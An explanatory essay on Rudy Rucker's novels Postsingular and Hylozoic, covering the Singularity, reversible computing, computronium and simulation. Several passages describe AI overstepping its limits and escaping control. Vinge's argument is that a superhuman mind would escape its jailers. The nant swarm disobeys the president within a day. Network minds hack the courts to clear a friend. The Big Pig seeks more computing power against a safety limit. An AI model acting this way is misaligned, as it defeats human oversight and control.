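# Rudy Rucker's Postsingular and Hylozoic: nanomachines, computronium and a reversed Singularity

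## What are Postsingular and Hylozoic, and which ideas do they build on?

*Postsingular* (2007) and its sequel *Hylozoic* (2009) are science fiction novels by the American writer Rudy Rucker. According to *Rudy Rucker* (2013), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, he studied mathematical logic and set theory at Rutgers, earned his doctorate there in 1973, and later won the Philip K. Dick Award for two novels about robots, *Software* and *Wetware*. He taught computer science at San José State University from 1986 to 2004.

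Tor Books published *Postsingular* in October 2007. Its opening had already appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction* as two stories, "Chu and the Nants" in June 2006 and the longer "Postsingular" that September. The first became chapter 2 of the novel and the second became chapters 3 and 4; with a short new prologue, they make up Part I. On 2 November 2007, Creative Commons (2007), the organisation that writes standard licences for sharing creative work, announced a free electronic edition that readers may copy but not sell or alter. In *Postsingular Free Online Now!*, Rucker reported 13,000 downloads in the first twenty-four hours. He expected no free edition of *Hylozoic*, because Tor wanted to compare sales with and without one, and the sequel came out in 2009 only as a paid book.

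In *Postsingular*, a San Francisco company called Nantel sends self-replicating machines called nants to Mars. The nants are the size of dust specks and turn whatever they meet into more nants. They consume Mars in two years and then start on the Earth, promising its inhabitants a new life in a simulation called Vearth, short for "virtual Earth". Ond Lutter, an engineer who helped to create the nants, writes a program that makes them run backwards. His autistic son Chu memorises it and carries it into the swarm, and the nants put back everything they have eaten, including people. Three years later Ond releases the orphids, nanomachines that settle on every surface without consuming it and link all objects and people into one network, the orphidnet. Artificial minds grow there, and the largest, the Big Pig, lets the nants loose again. A young couple, Thuy and Jayjay, stop them by unrolling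 a hidden eighth dimension of space, which gives every piece of matter a memory and a mind. *Hylozoic* is set in the resulting world, where everything is conscious and telepathic and alien races have begun to notice the Earth.

### The Singularity

The title *Postsingular* refers to the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented the best-known form of the idea at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that humans solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test solutions in their heads instead of out in the world. A greater-than-human mind would be faster again, and it could design a still better mind, which would arrive after a shorter wait. The statistician I. J. Good had described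 this loop in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added that such a machine would not remain anybody's tool, and that human models of the future would fail from that point on. The name suggests a black hole, and The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) explains the comparison by noting that an event horizon hides whatever lies behind it.

Vinge listed four ways the Singularity might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; people might join so closely with their machines that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In Rucker's plot, the nants follow the first route, while the orphidnet is both a network that wakes up and an interface that makes its users cleverer. Gizmodo's *Postsingular Is Rudy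 Rucker's Wildest Ride Yet* warns that this Singularity takes many more forms than the usual one, in which artificial intelligences improve themselves until they surpass us.

Two of Vinge's arguments reappear in *Postsingular* almost as plot points. He thought that no ban could hold, because each advance is so advantageous that a government forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. In the novel, the president approves the nants to beat the Chinese. Vinge also thought that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and who would find a way out given years of their own time. The comparison assumes that the prisoner wants to escape, which is a separate question from whether it could. Ond makes the same point about the president's hope of commanding a swarm vastly cleverer than he is, and the swarm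 stops following its orders within a day of its first broadcast.

### Uploading, computronium and Dyson spheres

The nants offer people mind uploading, the transfer of a mind into a computer. In the usual version, a machine records a brain in such detail that a program can reproduce its activity and carry on as that person. Philosophers disagree about whether the program would *be* that person or only someone new with the same memories. The disagreement matters more when the recording kills the original, as it does in the novel, where the nants take a body apart to measure it. Rucker (2007), in *Postsingular Writing Notes*, the working journal he later put online, explains why the original must be destroyed by citing the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out making an exact second copy of an unknown quantum state while keeping the first. This explanation works only if a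 mind depends on its exact quantum state; if it doesn't, a coarser copy might be enough.

An uploaded population could run on computronium, which is matter rearranged so that as much of it as possible does computation. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT introduced the word in 1991 for a kind of programmable material, and science fiction writers extended it to whole planets. The idea for the power supply comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors and catch nearly all of its light. A Dyson sphere in this sense is a swarm of separate pieces, because a single rigid bubble would break up, as Rucker noted when he worked out his own. If the pieces are made of computronium, the planets provide the material, the sun provides the energy, and further shells outside the first can run on the first one's waste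 heat.

### Running backwards and running ahead

The reversal in chapter 2 depends on a real idea in computer science. In a reversible computation, every state has only one possible predecessor, so you can always work out the earlier states from the current one. Most everyday logic is not reversible. For example, the operation AND takes two bits (each a 0 or a 1) and gives 1 only if both are 1, so a result of 0 could come from three different inputs. The controlled NOT, which leaves the first bit unchanged and flips the second whenever the first is 1, is reversible.

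| Input | After AND | After controlled NOT |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |

A 0 in the AND column could have come from any of three inputs. In the last column, each result occurs only once, and applying the controlled NOT again restores the original input. For example, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1 and then 1, 0 again.

A practical reason to make a computer reversible is to save energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A reversible computer erases nothing, so in principle it can avoid releasing this heat. In the novel, Ond says that Nantel made the nants reversible to save energy, which also made it possible to undo their work.

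Computational irreducibility concerns the opposite direction. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gave the idea its name, and his favourite illustrations are cellular automata: rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule turns one row into the next. Under the rule he numbered 30, look at a cell's left neighbour, and then at the cell together with its right neighbour. If the left neighbour is 1, or if at least one of the other two is 1, but not both of these things at once, the new cell is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Starting from a single 1, the rows go like this:

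```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The left edge soon looks regular, but the middle does not, and Wolfram conjectured that there is no quick way to jump to the pattern's thousandth row. Rule 90, which makes a cell 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, also produces an intricate pattern, but a short formula predicts it without computing the rows in between. For example, after 1,024 steps from a single 1, the row contains just two 1s, one at each end.

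A process can be both irreducible and reversible, so that you can run it forward or backward step by step but can't skip ahead. Ond faces such a process with the nants. He tells his wife, Nektar, that their collective behaviour is "Wolfram-irreducible" and that humans will therefore never really control them. Irreducibility doesn't strongly support that conclusion, because control doesn't always require detailed prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees without forecasting the path of a single air molecule, and Ond himself later makes every nant do what he wants with one well-chosen program. Irreducibility does prevent anyone from reliably predicting what a swarm will do if left alone.

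### Gnarl, hylozoism and panpsychism

Rucker calls what interests him in such processes "gnarl", meaning behaviour that is complex and unpredictable but not random. A flame has plenty of it, while a ticking clock has none because it repeats, and the hiss of an untuned radio has none because it lacks structure. The word is partly Californian slang, and in the novel it also describes the sort of junk a sculptor likes to collect.

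The title *Hylozoic* comes from hylozoism, the philosophical doctrine that all matter is alive, whose name combines the Greek words for matter and life. It is easily confused with panpsychism, the doctrine that everything has a mind or at least some trace of experience. But someone could think a bacterium is alive and doubt that it feels anything, or think an electron has some experience without calling it an organism. The awakened rocks in *Hylozoic* are alive and also have minds. Rucker himself believes in a version of conscious matter, and he was thinking about the idea before he had a plot.

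### An answer to *Accelerando*

The plot of *Postsingular* began as a disagreement with Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), which The American Interest's essayist called the quintessential Singularity novel. *Accelerando* follows one family through the Singularity in nine linked stories. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) summarises how computing power grows until a substantial fraction of the solar system's mass has gone from "dumb matter" to computronium. Kirkus Reviews described this computronium as microscopic artificial intelligences that surround their star and convert all spare mass into copies of themselves, a description that also fits Rucker's nants fairly well. Late in the book, Earth is still intact among the shells of computronium, but some of the minds in them want to break it up for a few per cent more memory and speed.

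Rucker read *Accelerando* in August 2005 and made notes for a review in *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, soon mixing story ideas with the criticism. He objected to the phrase "dumb matter" and disliked seeing the Earth treated as raw material. He considered a plot in which humanity placates the machines by giving them the planet's interior, then dropped it: "I want to beat the machines, not appease them." He wanted to write an "answer song", a record that replies to somebody else's hit. He had in mind "The Dawn of Correction", the Spokesmen's reply to Barry McGuire's "Eve of Destruction".

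Rucker took longer to decide how to beat the machines. In the first sketch, two hippies in a tree house, already named Nektar and Ond, persuade space to twitch and shake the nants off. He then considered a Zen riddle that kills nants and a being made of dark matter, before deciding that a "hard science fix" would be more commercial. His son, Rudy Jr., proposed turning the sun off for a minute, and then a computer virus. In Rucker's notes by 7 September, the virus sends the nants back along their own path, and Chu, until then only a victim, unwittingly carries it. Rucker wrote the story between 12 and 19 September, changed its working title from "Nektar and the Nants" to "Chu and the Nants" because the boy had come to dominate it, and sold it to *Asimov's* within the week. He decided to write a novel the following January, and for two months that spring he planned to leave both *Asimov's*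 stories out of it.

In the same notebook, Rucker complains that he is "a little tired of hearing about the Singularity". He wrote that it had become "an article of faith about the future", like virtual reality in the 1990s or space stations in the 1960s, and he thought widely held beliefs about the future were always wrong. Two years later, io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker* described him as a former mocker of the Singularity who now believed in it because it opened up so many story ideas.

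The change was less neat than this suggests. In the 2005 notes, the next paragraph praises Stross for facing the Singularity directly and working out what it might be like, so Rucker's weariness and enthusiasm date from the same few weeks. He could also value the Singularity as a source of good stories without expecting it to happen. The remarks that io9 quotes fit this reading. In them, Rucker calls the jibe about a "rapture for nerds" a defensive move, but he also admits to some annoyance at the organised Singularity conferences and at Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose bestseller had popularised the idea. His real disagreement was with fellow writers who said that nobody could set a story after the Singularity, because he thought that was what science fiction was for. In an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he said "there's a dream" of computers with minds as powerful and creative as ours, but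 he didn't say when it might come true.

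## How do the nants turn planets into a computer, how is it reversed, and what would be lost?

In the first chapter of *Postsingular*, Rucker gives Jeff Luty, the founder of Nantel, a reason to want to leave the physical world. At seventeen, Luty and his best friend, Carlos Tucay, set up a homemade rocket on a California beach with a few thousand of Luty's nanochips in its nose. It explodes on the ground, and a metal tube from its side kills Carlos. The chips broadcast their positions, so Luty's phone shows Carlos's face in red dots where they hit him. Years later, Nantel promotes nants as a future medical treatment, but Ond tells Nektar that this is a story for investors and regulators. Luty really wants a perfect virtual world he can control, and Ond suspects he hopes to find Carlos in it.

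President Dick Dibbs backs the project for more practical reasons. His advisers expect a military planning tool and better control of the climate, and the vice president's old company plans to sell advertisements in the sky. They skip the environmental reviews and send a case of nants to Mars. Two years later, Mars is gone and a shell of nants surrounds the Sun at the distance of Mars's former orbit. From Earth, the night sky looks pale silver and starless. Then the nants tilt their bodies to form pictures. The first shows Dibbs with his jacket over his shoulder, between advertisements for cars and fast food.

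By the next dawn the pictures have dissolved into a muddle of colours. Ond recognises the double spirals that appear in it as Belousov–Zhabotinsky scrolls, patterns that cellular automata can produce without any overall plan. A day later the scrolls have linked up into something like the surface of a brain, which ignores the Earth for a month.

### How large a computer?

Rucker used Mathematica to work out the size of the shell. If you spread a ball of radius *R* over a sphere of radius *D*, the thickness of the layer is the ball's volume divided by the sphere's area, or *R*³/(3*D*²). For *D*, Rucker used 230 million kilometres, which is about right. For *R*, he used 6,800 kilometres, which is roughly the diameter of Mars rather than its radius of 3,390 kilometres. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, doubling the radius made his results about eight times too large.

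| | Rucker's notes | With the correct radius |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of Mars | 6,800 km | 3,390 km |
| Thickness of the shell | 2 mm | 0.25 mm |
| Nants of one cubic micron | 10³⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁸ |
| Operations per second, at a billion per nant | 10⁴⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁴⁷ |

A quarter of a millimetre is still 250 layers of nants, so the idea still works. But the mistake affects the plot. Ond says the nants want the Earth because it will double their capacity, which is about right if Mars is slightly larger than the Earth, as it is in Rucker's notes. The Earth actually has 6.6 times the volume of Mars, so eating it would leave the nants with between seven and eight times their present capacity, a far stronger motive than the one Ond gives them.

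The nants have to be reversible computers to run at this speed, because ordinary ones would need more power than the Sun gives out, which is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If each operation erased just one bit, 10⁴⁸ operations a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ watts at Landauer's minimum for room temperature, or about eight times the Sun's output. Even the corrected total would take slightly more than the Sun's output.

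### The bargain with Dibbs

The nants offer Dibbs a deal in which they take the Earth apart and, in return, run Vearth and give every living creature a place in it. In *Mind, Matter, Markets*, a chapter of his book on the Singularity in science fiction, Raulerson (2013) observes that at first everybody seems to win. People get a life without danger or disease, and the simulation leaves most of the computer free for the nants' thoughts. Dibbs, whom Raulerson describes as a Christian fundamentalist and neoconservative, also gets to remake civilisation on an American model.

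"Nant Day", the chapter about the attack, supports most of this. Dibbs beckons from the sky like a messiah, and Nektar dreads a fake heaven with him as its God. Raulerson also quotes Luty promising that Vearth will be free of germs, but Luty doesn't say this in the chapter. The promise suits his character, since in a scene that survives in Rucker's *Postsingular Outtakes*, he puts a latex sheet over a woman's mouth before kissing her.

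In this bargain, Dibbs gives away something that isn't his, and most people never get a chance to refuse. Chu's friend Willy thinks he was asleep when the nants took him. A mob storms the White House and corners Dibbs, who dissolves into a cloud of nants. Nobody can enforce the bargain, either. On the day of the launch to Mars, Ond told Nektar that people would have no way to make the swarm keep simulating the Earth, and they have even less power over it once they are inside the simulation.

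### Running the nants backwards

Ond writes his program by hand because the nants can read anything on a computer and would protect themselves against it. It fills thirty pages with blocks of eight letters and digits, too many for him to memorise. Luty has refused to use the program and has had Ond thrown out of Nantel. On the evening before the attack, Ond gives the pages to Chu, who studies them all the next day. At dusk the power fails, and Ond starts a generator to run the air filters and specially tuned antennas that keep the swarm away from the house. By morning Chu has memorised every block. Late that afternoon he runs outside, and the nants eat him and his memory of the code. The code resembles one of their own security updates, so they pass it on. It takes effect after about an hour, and the scrolls in the sky begin to turn inwards.

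An hour's delay makes sense because a signal needs about twenty-one minutes to reach the far side of the shell, 380 million kilometres from the Earth. Chu reappears after roughly another hour, which suggests that the nants run backwards about as fast as they ran forwards. They restore the Earth, reassemble Mars and shrink back into their original case, which a Chinese missile destroys.

Some summaries of the novel are imprecise about these details. Gizmodo says the nants strip the world of organic matter, but they also eat bare rock, which is nearly all Mars has. Booklist's review, which Rucker reprints on his page for the novel, credits Ond with a "nant-busting virus". Ond does call it a virus, but it does more than kill the nants, which would have left everyone they had eaten dead.

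Luty objects that random inputs from outside will make the plan fail, and he has a point. A reversible computer can work out its past from its present state only if nothing has interfered with it, and sunlight and wind have been pushing the nants about all along. If you played a billiard break backwards and nudged one ball, the rest would miss each other and never form the triangle again. Ond replies that the nants see their pasts as networks, so they can undo their steps even when their positions are off. He seems to have in mind a record of what each nant took and from which neighbour, which would not depend on where the nants had since moved.

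Ond says that each nant keeps a trace of everything it has done. But a nant has a billion bytes of memory, or eight billion bits, and performs a billion updates a second, so storing even one bit per update would fill its memory in eight seconds. It could instead record only its physical work and rely on reversible computation for its thinking. Even then, a cubic micron of rock contains about eighty billion atoms, ten for every bit of the nant's memory. A short description might be enough for a repetitive crystal. Living tissue is harder, though Rucker suggests in his notes that nants might convert a blade of grass so smoothly that its components stay largely intact.

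The nants have also been giving off light and heat. Light that left them a day ago is now 26 billion kilometres away, and Ond's program can't retrieve it. That does no harm if the nants still have the information in memory. Heat is a bigger problem because it carries away details of atomic motion that nobody has stored. The nants might put every cell of Chu's body back in place but with its atoms moving differently, though I doubt that difference would matter to many parents.

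If a mind depends on the exact quantum state of the brain, as Rucker's appeal to the no-cloning theorem assumes, the boy who returns is probably only a close copy of Chu. If it doesn't, the nants could have measured people without killing them.

The reversal also erases whatever happened in Vearth. Chu remembers nothing of it, and Willy will lose his time there too. If the simulated people were conscious, billions of them lose up to a day or two of their lives, which nobody in the chapter mentions.

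### Rucker's case against Vearth

Rucker first argued against trading a real planet for a simulated one in his 2005 notes on *Accelerando*. He repeated the argument in *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality* (Rucker, 2008), a blog post for readers who had questioned the science in *Postsingular*. He compares creating Vearth to filling in wetlands to build a cinema that shows nature films.

Rucker first argues that computronium is a "spurious concept", because matter already computes. Particles interact according to physical laws, and on this view each interaction is a step in a computation. In his notes, he cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a few grams of matter can hold 10²⁸ bits, or around a hundred thousand per atom. A nant stores about a tenth of a bit per atom. By that measure, turning a planet into nants would leave only a millionth of its capacity.

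But nobody can use a pebble's computation to add up a column of figures. One of Rucker's readers, Sam Walker, pointed out that artificial grass would have the advantage of being programmable. In *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 2*, Rucker called this "a key point" and agreed that nobody yet knows how to get instructions into ordinary matter or answers out of it. This is a significant concession, because computronium is supposed to provide that control.

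Rucker's next argument relies on computational irreducibility. He holds that fully simulating some number of particles over some number of years takes about as many particles and years. A smaller computer has to use shortcuts, such as repeating backgrounds and copying wood grain from a picture. Some readers proposed simulating only the outer hundred kilometres of the Earth. This would cut the volume to about a twentieth, but Rucker answered that it was only a "linear speed-up" and that Vearth would need a logarithmic one. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dividing that by twenty leaves 5 × 10⁴⁸, whereas the logarithm of 10⁵⁰ is 50.

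Rucker's own figures for the nants support his view. Ond claims that they can easily simulate the Earth's surface down to the atomic level. The top metre alone contains about 5 × 10⁴³ atoms, so the corrected shell could perform about 3,000 operations per second for each one. Programs that simulate individual atoms usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Even with only one operation per atom per step, the nants would take around ten thousand years to simulate one second of that top metre.

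This rules out an exact Vearth but not a good approximation. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without tracking the atoms in the Moon, because they need only its position. Irreducibility also has not been proved for many natural processes.

In his notes, Rucker then objects to his own argument. Nants that use the whole planet have its entire mass to compute with, and might match the planet without shortcuts. He replies that a dismantled Earth would be like a powerful computer with a blank disk. He also writes there that the Earth's surface has "the logical depth of a billion years". Logical depth, a measure devised by the physicist Charles Bennett, is the amount of computation needed to produce something from its shortest description. As Rucker explains in *Collected Essays* (2012), a million letter A's and a million random letters are both shallow, because a computer can just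 print them. An oak is deep because its genes are a fairly short program that takes a lot of work to run.

Logical depth means the Earth would take a very long computation to produce again from scratch, but it doesn't make the Earth hard to copy, just as anyone can photocopy a proof that took a century to find. Rucker accepts that nanomachines might record every blade of grass before destroying it, but asks why they would bother when the grass already does what a simulation of it would do. One answer in his notes is that the nants also want the rock underneath. Readers offered other answers. Christopher Moody wrote that he wanted a more durable body because he loved life, and that Rucker's novels had taught him to think of the soul as software. Rucker replied that he still more or less believed this, but that the software went deeper than he had realised, down to the laws of physics. He expected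 people to grow new bodies instead.

Rucker claims to have proved more in some versions of his argument than in others. In *The Great Big Beautiful Tomorrow* (2012), he discussed a Cory Doctorow novella in which machines record the Earth as they take it apart. He allowed that "maybe this could work" and asked instead what the point was. In a later repost, *Reality is NOT a Simulation*, he said that a simulation could not match reality perfectly, even in principle. The earlier position is easier to defend, because his argument from irreducibility does not rule out a simulation on a computer as large as the thing being simulated.

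Rucker calls his alternative the Great Awakening, which is also the title of an essay he published in *Asimov's* in August 2008. He predicts that digital machines will wither away as people learn to communicate telepathically with natural objects, whose computations will replace those of the machines. The awakened world would break up the old computers and keep their data as smells, flames and flows of water. He offers this as a forecast as well as a plot, but the telepathy has no known mechanism. He also assumes that the data would survive the move, much as the supporters of Vearth assume that people would.

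### How much of a world does a simulation need?

The opposing view is that a simulation needs to include only what its inhabitants notice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this in his 2003 simulation argument, which concludes that we are probably living in a simulation unless advanced civilisations almost never simulate their ancestors. He proposed leaving out the Earth's interior and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. Most of the computation then goes into simulating brains. Rucker allows 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human being, more than Bostrom's highest estimate for a brain. At that rate, ten billion people would need 10²⁸ operations a second, less than a billionth of a billionth of what the nants can do.

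The deal with Dibbs depends on savings like these. Vearth is supposed to leave most of the nants' capacity free, which Rucker's principle rules out for a full simulation of the Earth. The nants can keep their promise using very little of their capacity if they simulate only what people perceive, but then they have promised an experience of the Earth rather than the Earth itself. Unseen events would also need believable effects later. A mutation in a remote forest can start an epidemic years afterwards, and a simulation that skipped the forest would have to invent the epidemic. The resulting history could be convincing but different from the one the real Earth would have had.

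Several of Rucker's readers were content with that. Vidar Hokstad argued that a simulation could arrange unobserved atoms at random and nobody would know. Rucker answered that the details might not be random, but Hokstad was asking only whether anyone could tell. Rucker's belief that consciousness is universal gives him a better reply, though it works only for those who share the belief. If every pebble is an observer, nothing goes unobserved, so there is nothing the simulation can leave out.

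In "Nant Day", Willy is the only ordinary inhabitant of Vearth who describes it. He calls Chu on a video screen and says he is delighted with Vearth and that it feels almost real, but he can tell it's a simulation and compares living there to being a cartoon character. Later in the novel, Jayjay lives through sixty simulated years, which Rucker's notes call a "dream", and is still a young man afterwards. By Rucker's rule, a full simulation of sixty years would take about sixty years to run, so Jayjay's simulated world must leave out most of the real one.

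## What happens when a network of nanomachines covers the Earth?

After Nant Day, the government executes President Dibbs for treason. Nantel declares bankruptcy to escape its lawsuits, then reopens as ExaExa and rehires Ond as chief technical officer. Luty disappears before the police can arrest him. Three years later, Ond knows that Luty is living secretly in ExaExa's laboratory and wants to build better nants.

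Ond responds with the orphids, which he has designed to hunt down and destroy any rival nanomachine. He compares the contest to chess and says he is "a rook and a bishop ahead". Nektar wants him to turn Luty in to the police instead. Ond refuses, partly out of pity and partly because he thinks losing such a mind would be like smashing the Venus de Milo. He releases the orphids to protect the planet from Luty. Their design comes partly from the nants, which sent Nantel code for quantum computing and for understanding human language before Ond reversed them.

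### How the orphids get loose

On the first of September, Ond takes his family to a cookout on the Merz Boat, the home of a sculptor and cuttlefish trapper named Craigor and his wife, Jil. He has about a hundred orphids in a vial in his pocket. ExaExa has tested them for a year, but its executives won't formally approve their release. Ond says he has informal approval, and Nektar answers that he gave it to himself.

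Ond offers to tag Craigor's cuttlefish so that the animals can file their own reports with the federal agencies that license him. Craigor likes the idea, but Jil says she doesn't want orphids on her boat or on her children. Nektar then hits Ond's wrist with a beer bottle, and the vial rolls across the deck. Chu, now twelve, is screaming for everyone to stop yelling. He picks up the vial, opens it and throws it into the air.

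Chu therefore releases the orphids, but most of the responsibility is Ond's. Ond brought them to the party intending to open the vial, and he was already broadcasting the event live. Craigor's consent covers one boat at most. Ond says that "this is gonna happen anyway", which is Vinge's argument against bans, but the only apparent competitor is his own employer, ExaExa. He later tells reporters that ExaExa's real complaint is that he let the orphids out before the company had found a way to charge for them.

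A minute after Ond releases the orphids, Nektar asks whether he has an undo signal, as he had for the nants. He doesn't, so he can't use the one method known to have saved the Earth from a swarm. Orphids are quantum computers, and contact with their surroundings keeps collapsing their quantum states, which destroys the information they would need to run backwards.

### How many orphids?

| | Nants | Orphids |
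|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Whatever they meet | Dust floating in the air |
| Growth stops | When the material runs out | At one or two per square millimetre |
| Memory of each | 10⁹ bytes | 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Operations per second, each | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |
| Number | 10³⁹ | 10²² |
| Operations per second, all together | 10⁴⁸ | 10³⁷ |
| Reversible | Yes | No |

By Rucker's figures in the novel, the whole orphidnet has a hundred-billionth of the power of the nant shell, or about a sixteen-billionth if you use the correct radius for Mars. At Ond's rate of 10¹⁸ operations a second per person, the orphidnet still equals 10¹⁹ people, or about twenty thousand for every square metre of the planet. Ond understates this when he compares it to a pile of human brains covering the Earth a hundred people deep.

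The growth rate is also consistent with Ond's forecast of a day. Going from a hundred orphids to 10²² takes about 66 doublings, which at three minutes each is a little over three hours, so there is plenty of time for the growth to slow down. A smooth sphere the size of the Earth would have room for only about 10²¹ orphids at two per square millimetre, but leaves, walls and furniture could easily supply ten times as much surface.

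The petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) of memory in each orphid is harder to believe. In a later scene, diseased orphids cover a man's skin a billion times more densely than usual. If they lie in a single layer, each can be only about thirty nanometres wide, which leaves room for a few million atoms. Each atom would have to store more than two billion bits. Quantum computing doesn't obviously help, because nobody can read more than one ordinary bit out of each quantum bit.

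### Life in the orphidnet

The orphids join their positions into a mesh of triangles over every surface, so the network holds a moving model of everything on Earth. They pick up sound from vibrations in the air. Within hours they learn to send pictures directly into people's brains, apparently with tiny magnetic fields, and Craigor throws away his special contact lenses. He finds he can switch the pictures off and control who gets into his thoughts. But nobody can switch off the orphids on their own skin, so even people who switch off the pictures can still be seen.

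Ond discovers this the same night, while a lynch mob is after him. He asks the orphids to hide him, but they refuse because he had insisted at a design meeting that nobody should be able to tamper with the mesh. They do disable the cameras following him and change every record of his address. Artificial minds that emerged in the network that night go further and hack the courts to get the charges against him dropped. They are trying to help, but they are also deciding how the law should treat their friends.

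Some privacy survives for those who can pay. People can send encrypted messages, and ExaExa coats its laboratory with an expensive varnish that blocks the orphids' signals. As a result, the orphids can watch almost everyone on Earth, but not the man they are supposed to guard against. Meanwhile, Nektar stars in *Founders*, a round-the-clock soap opera about her life, and sponsors pay her for each viewer.

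Advertising soon spreads everywhere. Jayjay, who lives on the street with Thuy and two friends, sees about two hundred advertisements in one day for Dick Too Dibbs, the executed president's cousin and a candidate for the same office. Jayjay trains virtual guard dogs to chase the advertisements away, but new ones get past them. When Nektar criticises Too Dibbs, beetle-shaped software invades her orphids and shows her visions of Chu's murder to make her record an endorsement. Luty is behind the campaign because he expects a pardon from Too Dibbs. His recruits include people being treated for orphidnet addiction, who plant the advertisements in exchange for beds.

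The network also does much good, and access is free. Engineers use it to design cheap kits for converting cars to electricity, along with solar cells that drivers can paint on the roof, and petrol disappears. Jayjay never finished high school but sits in on physics seminars at Berkeley, and within months he invents a form of teleportation. Thuy leaves an office job she hates and develops a new kind of novel, made of her own memories, images and music. Anyone can search for unused things that their owners would give away. Poverty remains, though, and the group still sleeps in the hallway of a job centre and uses the network to find dustbins with food for breakfast.

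Gizmodo's review concludes that "both versions of the Singularity suck in some ways". It criticizes the orphidnet for its advertisements, viruses, loss of privacy and addiction. Its case against Vearth draws on a simulation late in the novel in which trees become crude shapes for lack of processing power and some people are stuck in cheap, low-resolution homes. Dibbs's trial had already revealed that he told the nants to simulate only registered members of his own party. Charlie Jane Anders similarly calls Rucker's Singularity "much weirder and more ambivalent" than the usual one in a San Francisco Bay Guardian review that he quotes on his page for the book.

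The nants and the orphids are both bad, but the nants are worse. They take people apart without their consent, and most of the victims would never reappear, even as software. The orphids leave everyone alive in a world that still has real trees, and the internet of 2007 already had most of their network's problems. If the story stopped there, Ond could reasonably defend the orphids, though not the way he released them.

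### Beezies and the Big Pig

Minds that nobody programmed form in the orphidnet's traffic, as eddies form in a stream. Ond names them beezies after the Belousov–Zhabotinsky (BZ) scrolls he had seen in the nant sky. Small beezies combine into larger ones through a few dozen levels, up to a single mind called the Big Pig. In his summary of the book, Rucker calls the beezies "helpful agents", and for most of the novel they are. They say human thoughts are their favourite thing to look at.

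People who let beezies do part of their thinking are called kiqqies, from "kilo-IQ". Kiqqies can send out agents to search every library, run simulations and argue through the possibilities. They then absorb the results almost as if the ideas were their own. On the first night, Chu and the beezies work out a code more than three million digits long by timing how quickly cuttlefish vanish into a parallel world.

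But the extra intelligence stays in the network. When a dog chases Ond's bicycle and startles him out of the orphidnet, he can hardly remember what he was just doing there, because his memories are like web links without a browser to open them.

This explains much of the addiction. Someone who connects to the Big Pig feels that everything fits together in one magnificent theory, but can't say what the theory was after disconnecting. Jayjay thinks he would be a famous physicist if he could bring back even the approximate details. Thuy has a worse problem, because the Pig shows her one finished version of her novel after another, each better than the last, until she sees no reason to write it. She has sworn off the Pig a hundred times. Jayjay eventually gets some lasting good from it, but only with the help of a visitor from the parallel world who saves records of his mental states. He cuts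 down to one session every two weeks because he needs that long to work through the records.

Grandmaster Green Flash, a champion at a video game based on string theory, shows where the habit can lead. He connects to the Pig for days at a time, stops eating and drinking, and finally stops breathing. Jayjay's group finds him dead on a San Francisco pavement with a terrifying grin on his face. The novel doesn't settle how much of his death was due to starvation and how much to the diseased orphids glittering on his skin, which Luty later admits were one of his experiments. Two patients at the treatment centre are clearer examples. Friends carried them in malnourished, and both had been through the programme several times before.

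A shining fog of healthy orphids gathers over the body and eats the diseased ones within minutes, as Ond intended.

### How the defence fails

Luty watches such tests and learns from them. Behind his varnished walls, he breeds thousands of designs for a nant that orphids can't destroy. He also kidnaps Sonic, one of Jayjay's friends and a brilliant gamer, to look for weaknesses. Unlike Ond, who had to release one design and hope it was good enough, Luty can fail in private as often as he likes. His new nants are irreversible, so Ond's old trick won't work on them. He keeps them in the Ark of the Nants, a white box that opens to his thumbprint. Inside is a second, transparent container made of the only material nants can't eat.

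Luty had counted on the new president, Too Dibbs, for help, but Dibbs turns out to be smarter and more decent than his advertisements suggested. Dibbs dislikes Luty's plan to give ExaExa access to every citizen's mind and asks what is wrong with the Earth they have. Two days before the inauguration, Luty decides to open the ark the next morning.

By then the Big Pig has its own interest in the nants. Throughout the novel it has been putting short films into its users' heads of a branch in the wind, a snowdrift changing shape, and a breaking wave. Sonic wonders whether people serve as the Pig's glasses. Gizmodo says the Pig uses their brains for extra processing power, an idea that Jayjay suggests in the novel and then doubts. The films make more sense once Luty remarks that the Pig has nearly perfected its simulations of nature. In October, a screen in Luty's associate's office still showed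 real waves beside simulated ones, with stray triangles and squares appearing in the foam.

According to Rucker's notes, the Pig is "to some extent pro-nant" because it wants more computing power soon. But it is less reckless than Luty, and it uses the simulations to make sure it can reproduce earth, air, fire and water before it lets anyone destroy them.

The Pig has a strong motive, because an Earth made entirely of nants would have about a hundred billion times the power of the orphidnet. It can't get there by adding orphids, since Ond's main safety rule stops them from multiplying beyond a fixed density. The rule works exactly as he promised, but it leaves the largest mind on the planet with no room to grow. Ond had controlled how the machines would spread but not what the minds running on them would want, a problem he had once warned Nektar about with the nants.

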